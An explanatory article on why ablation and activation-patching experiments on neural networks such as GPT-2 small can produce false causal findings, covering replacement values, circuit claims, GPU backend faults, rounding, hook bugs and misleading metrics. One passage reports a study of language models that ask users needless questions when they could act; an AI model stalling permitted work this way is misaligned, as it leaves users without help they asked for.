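# Spurious causal findings from ablation experiments on trained neural networks

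## What an ablation experiment measures

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs, but nobody plans what each part will do. An ablation experiment is one way to find out. The researcher removes or overwrites one part of the trained network while it processes an input, leaves the rest running as usual, and compares the output with that of the intact network. If an ability disappears, the researcher infers that the part contributed to it. Neurologists reason similarly about patients with brain injuries, and some researchers borrow their term "lesion" for an ablation.

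Ablation belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it, and ablation is the simplest intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, stress that a researcher can measure and set every variable inside an artificial network exactly, which a neurologist cannot do with a brain. Even with this control, a researcher can measure the effect of an ablation correctly and still draw a false conclusion about what that part of the network does.

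### The parts of a transformer

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs one number, its activation. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer. Their activations make up a vector, which is the input to the next part of the network.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each one. The stream starts as a vector that represents the token, and each block of the network adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is just the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of earlier layers.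 After the last block, the network uses the stream to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

A block has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. The second, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is an ordinary layer of neurons that handles each position separately. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that their outputs add up. Heads therefore look ideal to ablate, since removing one should remove one term from a sum.

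A component is any part of a network that a researcher can ablate: a neuron, a head, a layer, a block, or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation vector). *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) compares these options. Layers are few and quick to test, but each does so many jobs that an effect from ablating one explains little. Neurons are precise, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Directions can match a concept more closely, but there are infinitely many, and finding the right one requires fitting an extra tool that can introduce errors.

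### The effect, and what replaces the activation

Write *a* for the activation of a component and *v* for the value that the researcher puts in its place. The ablation is then do(a := v). The notation comes from causal inference, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for fixing an activation by hand while the rest of the computation proceeds normally. Let *m* be a metric, some number that measures the behaviour of interest on an input *x*. The effect of the ablation is the metric on the intact run minus the metric on the ablated run:

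effect = m(x) − m(x | do(a := v))

A positive effect means the component was helping. Researchers average the effect over many inputs, so a moderate average can hide a component that matters a lot on a few of them.

The measured effect of ablating a component includes any resulting changes in later components, unless the researcher holds those components fixed. Suppose a network's residual stream holds a single number, whose final value is the score. The stream starts at 0.5. On a given input, head A adds 2.0 and head B adds 1.0, which brings the stream to 3.5. A neuron in the next layer then adds whatever part of the stream exceeds 3, here 0.5, so the score is 4.0. If the researcher sets head A's output to zero, the stream reaches only 1.5, the neuron adds nothing, and the score is 1.5. The ablation effect is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5, of which 2.0 is what head A added directly and 0.5 is the change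 in the neuron's output.

Zero is only one possible replacement. The table shows the four common ones for head A, with invented values for the mean, the other input and the noise.

| Replacement | What takes the place of the activation | Value | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean ablation | The component's average activation over a dataset | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
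| Resample ablation | The component's activation on another input | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Noise | The original activation plus a random number | 2.4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |

The same head on the same input has four different effects, one of them negative, all correctly calculated. A report of head A's effect therefore needs to specify the replacement. Mueller and colleagues point out that zero has no inherent meaning as an activation, since a neuron may rest at some other value, and that an off-distribution state, which later layers never receive on ordinary inputs, can do damage by itself. Mean ablation is gentler, but its result depends on the dataset used to compute the average, because it removes only what varies across that dataset.

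Activation patching gives the researcher more control over what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one. The researcher measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the patched run for every component of interest. Both prompts are short English statements about where a landmark is, so the patch alters only what distinguishes the two landmarks.

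The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. (This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input.) Copying from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

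### GPT-2 small and the IOI circuit

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that fits on a laptop. It has 124 million parameters (weights) and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. Researchers refer to its heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

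The best-known case study is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric more than the alternatives, in part because a component that raises both logits equally leaves it unchanged. Over 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit of the two 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study that uses the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts.

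Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that changed the logits directly, then the heads that fed those heads, and so on. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass information about a token to the position after it |
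| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Register, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Register the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and shift the name movers' attention off "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
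| Negative name mover heads | 2 (10.7, 11.10) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do much of the name movers' work once those are gone |

To run a circuit alone, a researcher ablates everything outside it. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero ablation had given them noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of solving the task. The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, a faithfulness of 87%. However, they ablated only attention heads in this test and left all the MLPs in place. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

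### A ladder of claims

If ablating name mover 9.9 lowers the logit difference, one must still decide how strong a claim about the head that result supports. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks the claims from weak to strong: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role.

Correlation means that the component's activity varies with the behaviour. The name movers put most of their attention on the right name, but a head whose output had no effect might do the same. Decodability means that the activations also contain usable information, so a separate classifier trained on them can read off the right name, though the network itself may never use that information. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference between decoding and computing with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier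 can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but this does not yet show that the layer computes it.

An ablation measures an intervention effect, meaning that changing the component changes the output for the inputs, metric and replacement value the researcher used. To establish a specific causal contribution, the researcher must also show that the effect is particular to the behaviour in question and not a general disruption of the network. If removing an attention head impairs name-finding, arithmetic and spelling alike, the head affects name-finding but has no special connection with it. To test for this, Huang compared damage to a copying task with damage to arithmetic, and judged that the evidence from GPT-2 small showed an intervention effect but not a specific causal contribution.

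A claim about mechanistic role states what the component computes, which inputs it uses and which later components use its output. Ablation is not enough to establish such a claim. Wang and colleagues supported the label "name mover" with a different kind of test. They took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's weights and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

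Joshi and colleagues use an older ladder, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Correlation and decodability belong on the lowest rung, and an ablation effect belongs on the middle one. On either ladder, evidence for one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues apply this to circuits, arguing that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that particular ablation but does not show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

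Published work often makes causal claims without stating the assumptions they depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers, including the IOI paper, for these assumptions. None had a section on them, six discussed them in part, and five presented a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without stating what else would have to be true. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but it is weaker evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention one. The ten papers in the first audit were hand-picked, so that audit shows that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

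### Three kinds of false finding

An ablation study can report an effect that does not exist. The hardware may have miscalculated, the code may have removed something other than the attention head named in the results, or the difference may be due to chance. Chance is a plausible explanation when a study tests many components. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered for some task, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about seven.

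A study can also find a real effect and give it the wrong cause. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a researcher looking for neurons that handle subject-verb agreement finds one whose ablation makes "is" less likely relative to "are", but the neuron detects the word "dog". The drop would replicate on the same sentences, but it isn't evidence of how the model handles agreement in general. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of methods that break activations down into more readable parts, notes that an intervention can successfully manipulate a network without confirming the proposed account of what the network does when left alone. Damage from the replacement value also produces errors of this kind.

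The opposite error is to conclude that a component has no role because an experiment shows no effect. Sometimes the experiment could not have detected the role. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, which finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that represent "political leader", because both people are political leaders. Sometimes another component compensates for the ablated one. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls such cases overdetermined. When either of two causes is enough to produce a result, removing only one changes nothing, so a method that looks for changes will miss both.

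Mueller adds a less familiar reason, which is that dependence does not always pass along a chain. When a hiker survives by ducking a rolling boulder, the ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a component can affect an intermediate result without visibly affecting the final output. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had traced how the model continues numbered lists and found an important component in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but found nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the analysis using that component's activation as the metric instead of the model's output. This revealed the components feeding into it, which detect particular numbers, then runs of numbers, then increasing runs. Mueller concedes that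 tracing every such local link soon produces a graph too large for anyone to interpret.

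## Hardware and numerical faults

The effect of an ablation is the difference between two runs, so an arithmetic error in either run can create an effect that isn't there or reverse the sign of a real one. Interpretability researchers rarely write the arithmetic themselves. Many use TransformerLens, a library that attaches a hook (a point where the researcher can read or overwrite a value) to each notable activation in a transformer. TransformerLens relies on PyTorch, a general neural network library, which runs its calculations through a backend, software for one kind of processor. The backend for NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs) is CUDA, and the one for the GPUs in Apple's computers is MPS (Metal Performance Shaders). An error in the backend can make the results wrong even if the researcher wrote the experiment correctly.

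### A reversed baseline on a Mac

*MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, by the GitHub user pbalogh, reports a case of this on a Mac mini with an Apple M4 chip. The script ran GPT-2 small twice on the IOI sentence about Mary and John, once on the CPU (the computer's general-purpose processor) and once on the GPU through MPS, changing only the device name.

| | CPU | Apple GPU (MPS) |
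|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | 0.00% |
| Probability of "John" | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Logit difference | +3.36 | −0.99 |
| Most likely next word | "Mary" | "the" |

PyTorch gave no error or warning, and the outputs contained no infinities or undefined values, the usual signs of a broken calculation. Even the top prediction looked reasonable, since "gave a drink to the" is good English. The negative logit difference was the sign that something was wrong. pbalogh had run about 100 patching experiments before discovering the problem.

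Correcting for the error afterwards could not make any of those experiments valid. Suppose that ablating a head on this machine moves the logit difference from −0.99 to −0.60. The effect of −0.39 would suggest that the head hinders the task. But a network that ranks "John" above "Mary" is not doing the task, so the effect does not show how GPT-2 small does it.

The report covers one sentence on one computer, and pbalogh did not isolate the operation that failed. pbalogh attributes the error to PyTorch's MPS backend in general, citing dozens of open reports of silently wrong results there. In the project's source code, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the function that moves a model to the Apple GPU now includes a warning about silently incorrect results that refers to the report. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module*, the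 library automatically selects MPS only if the user has set an environment variable and has a recent enough version of PyTorch. This restriction may be temporary. In June 2026 the contributor danra (2026), in *Update locked PyTorch version to 2.10.0*, proposed a newer PyTorch for the project, partly to prepare for turning MPS back on by default once the necessary fixes are in.

Some backend faults are much easier to spot. Another user, mistovek016, in *[Bug Report] Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, reported that a Qwen language model produced mostly Chinese gibberish on a MacBook and normal text on a rented CUDA machine. Faults can also differ between chips from the same manufacturer. A post on Apple's developer forum, *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, describes an audio application that gives wrong results on the M1 chip and correct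 ones on the M2 and later, with the same model and code.

### Wrong products above 2^32 elements

The best-documented fault in the same backend affects batched matrix multiplication, which multiplies many pairs of matrices in one call. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-bit Index Range* (Niimi, 2026) reports that this operation goes wrong when the arrays have more than 2^32 elements, about 4.3 billion. A 32-bit number can label only that many positions, so a program that stores positions in 32 bits cannot label any more. The arrays for a single short sentence are far smaller, so pbalogh's fault must have had a different cause.

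Niimi compared each result with the same product computed on the CPU at 64-bit precision. For PyTorch 2.14.0, three rules, applied in this order, accounted for all 1,376 test outcomes with random inputs:

1. If the output has more than 2^32 elements, all of it is wrong when either input is a transposed view, meaning a matrix that the program reads with rows and columns swapped without rearranging it in memory. With any other input the output is correct.
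2. If the output is smaller than that, and an input that is a transposed or sliced view has at least 2^31 elements, PyTorch stops with an error.
3. If neither of these applies and an ordinary input has more than 2^32 elements, the matrices beyond that point give silently wrong products, and the earlier ones are correct.

In the last case, the wrong values are consistent with a position counter that has wrapped round to zero. Where PyTorch should use matrix 65,536 of the stack, the result equals the one for matrix 0. For a transposed input, the values match those of a program that ignores the transposition. Niimi could not see Apple's closed source code, so these matches do not establish the cause of the bug.

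Because of the order of the rules, for one shape of transposed input, a stack of 65,535 matrices gave the correct answer, 65,536 gave an error, and 65,537 gave a wrong answer without any error. A researcher who sees an error at one size and none at a slightly larger one might well assume that the larger run is correct.

Ordinary attention reaches this size. Each head computes a score for every pair of token positions, so a batch has batch size × heads × length² scores. With 32 heads and 4,096 tokens, a batch of 8 has 2^32 scores, which is within the limit, and a batch of 9 exceeds it. The limit matters only for "eager" attention, which computes the full table of scores, and, in some PyTorch versions, for "fused" attention, a faster routine that doesn't return the table. Researchers who want to read or edit attention patterns need the table, so they have to use eager attention.

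Niimi tested the fault on a public classifier that labels tweets as negative, neutral or positive. The model has 12 heads, and each tweet was padded to 512 tokens, so the limit falls partway through tweet 1,365 (counting from zero). A batch of 1,365 tweets gave exactly the same outputs as smaller batches. A batch of 1,366 corrupted the output for one tweet, the last, and changed its predicted label. A batch of 2,048 corrupted the outputs for 683 tweets, a third of the batch. The table shows the scores for the batch of 2,048. Recall is the share of tweets in a class that the model labels correctly.

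| | Correct calculation | Oversized batch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.713 | 0.639 |
| Recall, negative | 0.788 | 0.529 |
| Recall, positive | 0.740 | 0.504 |
| Recall, neutral | 0.656 | 0.758 |

Accuracy fell by only 7.4 points, but on the 683 corrupted tweets, recall was 0.010 for negative and 0.054 for positive because the model labelled 661 of them neutral. If these results had come from an ablation, they would seem to show that removing the component impairs recognition of positive and negative tweets but not neutral ones.

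Fused attention kept the correct accuracy of 0.713 on the same 2,048 tweets. If a researcher ran the intact model with fused attention and switched to eager attention in the ablated run to edit the attention scores, the 7.4-point drop would appear even if the edit did nothing. The corruption began partway through tweet 1,365, where heads 0 to 3 of the first layer were correct and heads 4 to 11 were wrong, so even a head-by-head comparison could wrongly suggest that some heads behave differently from others.

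Niimi exposed the cause by moving every tweet 1,024 places along the batch. The same positions were still corrupted, although they now held different tweets. Repeating the experiment on a second Mac would not have revealed the fault. That machine, which had a different M2-generation chip and was tested under two versions of macOS, matched the first in all 6,156 runs, including the size of the largest error. The same tests gave correct results in all 2,530 runs on an NVIDIA A100. All 11 PyTorch releases that Niimi tried, from 2.4.1 to 2.14.0, had some form of the fault. Niimi did not test M1, M3 or M4 chips.

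Gradients can also be wrong. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a value inside the network changed slightly, and some researchers use gradients to estimate many ablation effects at once. With an output just above the limit, Niimi found cases where the output was correct but the gradients were wrong, so checking the model's answers would have missed the error.

### Rounding, batch size and near-ties

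The faults described so far repeat exactly. Other numerical differences come from correct arithmetic and vary with the chip and batch size.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of digits and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that GPU software splits the long sums in matrix multiplication into pieces and adds the pieces in an order that depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, including the batch size. Some routines add the pieces in whatever order they finish, so the order can change from one run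 to the next.

The differences between GPUs are tiny at 32-bit precision. Cooper and colleagues multiplied identical inputs of seven shapes at this precision on three NVIDIA GPUs (A100, L40S and H100), using NVIDIA's standard library. No shape gave identical results on all three. When two chips disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, but the largest difference was between 0.3 and 5 millionths of the output's scale. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits and has rounding errors about 10,000 times larger.

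Rounding differences can change the text a model generates, even under greedy decoding, where the model always adds the most likely next token. If a model gives "so" a probability of 30.02% and "thus" 30.00%, a rounding difference can swap their order. Every later token then depends on "thus" instead of "so", and after a few hundred tokens the two texts may have reached different answers. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect in 2025, and Cooper and colleagues summarise their results. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9% and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each answer that changes between right and wrong moves the score by more than three percentage points. Reasoning models gave diverging texts on essentially every problem, usually within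 the first 100 tokens. Where the texts diverged, the probabilities of the two leading tokens differed by a fraction of a percent.

A difference in batch size can imitate an ablation effect. Saving activations takes memory, so a researcher might run the intact model on 32 problems at a time and the ablated model on 8. Some answers would then change even if the ablated component did nothing. Over thousands of problems, the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right should roughly cancel and leave accuracy almost the same, but over 30 problems they may not. The share of texts that changed is a more misleading measure than accuracy, because changes in either direction add to it and a long text almost always changes somewhere.

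Rounding affects measurements of a single next token much less than it affects long generated answers. When Niimi compared the classifier's GPU outputs, in batches small enough to avoid the fault, with CPU outputs for 1,000 tweets, the largest relative difference in the logits was 0.00006, and no label changed. An error of that size would barely change the IOI logit difference of 3.56. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain a large effect on the logit difference, but it may well explain a small effect on the accuracy of long generated answers.

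Yuan and colleagues kept the weights in 16 bits and did the arithmetic in 32, which cut the share of problems with diverging texts to below 3.4%. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition for each matrix shape. Their results were then identical to the last bit on all three GPUs for the seven shapes, and a given text's results did not depend on how many others shared the batch, up to the 64 they tested. Their method covers only the layers that multiply by a weight matrix, though these account for most of the computation. It also does not fully protect an ablation study from near-ties, since an ablation that shifts the logits slightly can flip a token, and the resulting difference between texts may be real but too minor to report.

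Cooper and colleagues also traced some apparent divergence between GPUs to the prompt. The prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 model inserts the current date, so the model's input changed when tests ran past midnight. This raised the measured rate of divergence by up to 37.6 percentage points in cases that would otherwise have shown none. If an ablation experiment ran the intact model on Monday and the ablated model on Tuesday, any difference caused by the date would look like an effect of the ablated component.

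### Thompson's evolved chip

A wiring diagram can mislead even when every measurement is right. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes a circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm on a reconfigurable chip, whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a new configuration. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one using 100 cells and no clock, the timing signal that keeps the parts of an ordinary digital chip in step. The algorithm loaded each candidate design onto the physical chip, scored it, and bred new designs from the best. It could therefore use any physical property of the chip that raised the score, including those a human engineer would not have thought to use.

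Thompson wanted to know which cells the final circuit needed, so he clamped cells to a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked, which is an ablation study in hardware. Clamping many of the cells made no difference. But clamping some others made the circuit perform worse, even though they had no chain of connections through which they could affect the output. Thompson thought they probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also performed worse when he loaded the same design into a different area of the same chip.

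Clamping those cells had a real effect that would have appeared on every repeat. The ablation result alone might suggest that the cells passed a signal to the output along the wires, but that conclusion would have been wrong. Ordinary digital chips are built to prevent this kind of leakage, and one transformer head cannot affect another through the power supply. Still, the computation has links that the network diagram leaves out. The texts in a batch are not supposed to affect each other, but in Niimi's classifier a tweet's label could depend on its place in the batch. Ordinary rounding can also make the last digits of a text's output depend on how many other texts are in the batch.

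### Checks on the machine

The easiest check is to run the intact model on the CPU and compare its logits with the GPU's before ablating anything. A single sentence was enough to reveal pbalogh's fault, but comparing the first 100 tweets of Niimi's oversized batch would have shown a perfect match, because the first 1,365 were all correct. The comparison therefore has to use the experiment's full batch size and include the last items. It also needs a tolerance, because CPUs and GPUs round differently. Niimi set it at ten times the largest error in small runs far below the limit, with a minimum value for each precision.

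The reference should avoid the suspect hardware as far as possible. Niimi generated the inputs afresh on the CPU instead of copying them back from the GPU, so that a copying error could not affect both sides and cancel out. A second GPU can also be an unreliable reference. The A100 got all the matrix products right, but a simpler CUDA operation, which fills an array with consecutive numbers, left zeros after position 2^32 without raising an error. Comparing two libraries has a similar weakness. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes new tests that compare the library's models with the original Hugging Face versions. These should catch mistakes in how TransformerLens connects to a model, but both versions can give the same wrong answer if they run on the same faulty backend.

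Repeating the run at a second precision helps distinguish rounding error from a fault. An effect caused by rounding should shrink at higher precision, while a fault in counting positions should still occur in the same places. In Niimi's tests, the matrix products failed at the same batch sizes in 16-bit and 32-bit precision.

A no-op intervention tests the experimental setup by running the same hook and code as the ablation but overwriting the activation with its own value. The output should not change. If it does, the size of the change is the noise floor, and an ablation effect must be clearly larger than that to count. This test would catch a switch from fused to eager attention in the ablated run. It would not have caught pbalogh's fault, because the intact and no-op runs would have given the same wrong answer, and the measured effect would have been exactly zero.

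Both arms of the comparison also need the same prompts (including any date), in the same order and batch size, on the same chip. If the measure is the accuracy of generated text, rerunning the intact model with a different batch size shows how far rounding alone moves the score. Splitting a large batch into smaller ones can also reveal faults, because the answers should agree apart from rounding. Niimi released a guard that protects more directly against the size fault by stopping any MPS operation on an array of 2^32 elements or more. Applied to the recorded runs for all 11 PyTorch versions, its rule would have stopped all 481 silent failures and 630 of the 4,095 correct runs. The guard made a small training loop 1.73 times slower but did not measurably slow large attention calculations, which are the ones that need it.

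## Ablation code that removes the wrong thing, and metrics that miss the damage

Ablation code can remove the wrong thing even on a machine that calculates correctly. Huang found such an error while auditing existing code for ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small, then checked the metric and the controls as well. Huang ran every experiment on a CPU, so the Apple GPU faults could not have affected the results.

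### Zeroing a slice of the wrong vector

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers per token. The network joins the 12 outputs into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the resulting 768 numbers, called channels, to the residual stream. Each channel is a weighted sum of all 768 inputs to the projection, so it can contain something from every head, and no group of 64 channels belongs to any one head.

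The code that Huang audited hooked the projection's output and zeroed 64 neighbouring channels, as if they still belonged to one head. This removes a mixture of pieces from all 12 heads. The code still runs without an error because the vector has the same length before and after the projection. The correct method is to zero the head's 64 numbers before the projection.

The difference is easiest to see in a layer with two heads and two channels. Suppose head A outputs 4, head B outputs 1, and the projection computes:

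channel 1 = A + 2B = 6

channel 2 = 3A − B = 11

Suppose also that the rest of the network uses only channel 2, so the score is 11.

| What the code sets to zero | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 11 | 11 | – |
| Head A, before the projection | 2 | −1 | −1 | 12 |
| Channel 1, labelled "head A" | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Head B, before the projection | 4 | 12 | 12 | −1 |
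| Channel 2, labelled "head B" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Head A produces the score and head B slightly lowers it, but the wrong code makes it look as if head B produces the whole score and head A contributes nothing.

Huang applied both methods to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a copying task. Each prompt gives four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "lamp river chair cloud. lamp river chair", and the model should continue with "cloud". The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Two random lists of five would also share none about 84% of the time, so the wrong code was no better than guessing at finding the important heads.

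The error is hard to notice because the wrong code still changes the model's output and produces a believable ranking. A no-op test that writes 64 channels back unchanged would not catch it, because that has no effect wherever the hook is. Ablating all 12 heads of a layer together would not catch it either, because zeroing everything before the projection and zeroing everything after it both remove the layer's whole attention output, apart from a constant that the projection adds. Results for whole layers are therefore safe from this error.

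Huang's tests check that the corrected hook zeroes only the requested head's numbers in the vector that enters the projection, and that removing the hook restores the original output. They also confirm that the wrong hook changes the logits without changing that vector.

Huang did not invent the faulty code for the audit, and the same mistake appears elsewhere. In *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user posted code that zeroes one head-sized slice of the attention output in a model with 32 heads per layer. The replies discuss the order in which hooks run and don't mention the projection. Two cases are too few to tell how common the error is, but a paper can rule it out by stating where the ablation is applied. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) both specify that they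 intervene on the input to the output projection. TransformerLens has a separate hook for the heads' outputs at that point, and TransformerLens' *The Hook System* uses it in its head ablation example.

### Other coding errors

A hook can also fail to remove anything. According to PyTorch's page on *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, PyTorch replaces an output only when the hook returns a new value, so a hook that edits a copy of the activation without returning it does nothing. An ordinary hook runs after the module has computed its output, according to PyTorch's documentation, so using one to edit the projection's input also does nothing. The corrected head ablation therefore needs a pre-hook, which runs before the module. If every head in a study has an effect of exactly zero, the hook is probably at fault.

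Ablation code can also remove too much if it leaves earlier hooks in place. TransformerLens automatically removes hooks that the researcher attaches for a single run, but other hooks stay until the researcher removes them. A loop over all 144 heads that never removed its hooks would ablate head 0.0, then 0.0 and 0.1 together, and so on. The damage reported for each head would include the damage from all the heads before it.

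Library updates can break working code. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update to Hugging Face's transformers library after which the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a single tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple (a list) whose first item was that tensor. This caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item to get the activations would now get only those for the first text in the batch. An ablation would then affect only that text, making the average effect look far too small. Dumas's own library caught the change on the first day because it tests each model as it loads. Its tests include checks that outputs have the expected shape and that interventions change the result, though code that ablates the wrong head would pass both of these checks.

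The scoring code can also be wrong. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied language models that ask the user needless questions instead of acting, and tried to correct this by changing activations and weights. For one model, their code did not stop at the end of the model's turn, so an answer like "d1" became "d1user". The scoring code misread such answers, which made the unedited model look worse than it was and every edit look better. In an ablation study, a baseline that is too low would instead hide damage. Zavattari and colleagues found the bug by checking whether the unedited model behaved in the evaluation as it had when they first collected its answers. They report five such bugs, two of which would have produced a false conclusion.

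### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

Even when the code removes the right component, the metric can miss the damage. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces head ablation to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how far accuracy fell. For most heads, accuracy changed little. But accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first, so removing an important head can leave it unchanged.

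Huang measured GPT-2 small's accuracy and log-probability on 200 copying prompts and 200 sums such as "Q: 7+5=". Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, in units called nats. It is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and falls as the probability falls.

| | Accuracy | Mean log-probability | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
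| Copying | 99.5% | −0.83 | 44% |
| Arithmetic | 0.0% | −7.44 | 0.06% |

Arithmetic accuracy is already at its floor, so no ablation can lower it. A researcher who used it as a check would see no drop after any ablation, and might conclude that the heads needed for copying are used only for copying.

Copying accuracy is near its ceiling, and it falls only if an ablation does enough damage to make another word the most likely. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of "cloud" from 44% to 29%, and the next most likely word has 10%. The model is much less confident, but accuracy doesn't change. A loss of this size is realistic. When Huang ablated the five most important heads one at a time, log-probability fell by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability by about a third.

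Heimersheim and Nanda add that accuracy can also exaggerate the importance of a component. Suppose the right answer leads the next-best answer by 2.5 logits and each of three heads contributes 1. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 1.5, so all three look unimportant. If the lead is only 0.5, removing any one head makes the answer wrong, so each looks indispensable even though it still contributes 1 logit.

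Log-probability has a ceiling too. If the right answer has only one plausible alternative, raising its lead from 5 logits to 8 changes the log-probability from −0.007 to −0.0003, a difference too small to show up in most reports. The logit difference has no such ceiling and would show the full 3-logit increase. On Huang's copying task the model was far from certain, so log-probability could rise or fall substantially.

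### Chosen heads against random heads

The head with the largest effect out of 144 may rank first partly because of luck in the choice of prompts. To address this, Huang split the 200 copying prompts into two halves before measuring anything. Huang used the discovery half to choose the five heads with the largest effects (heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0), then measured them again on the held-out half. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Both halves contain the same kind of prompt, though, so the result might not carry over to other kinds of copying.

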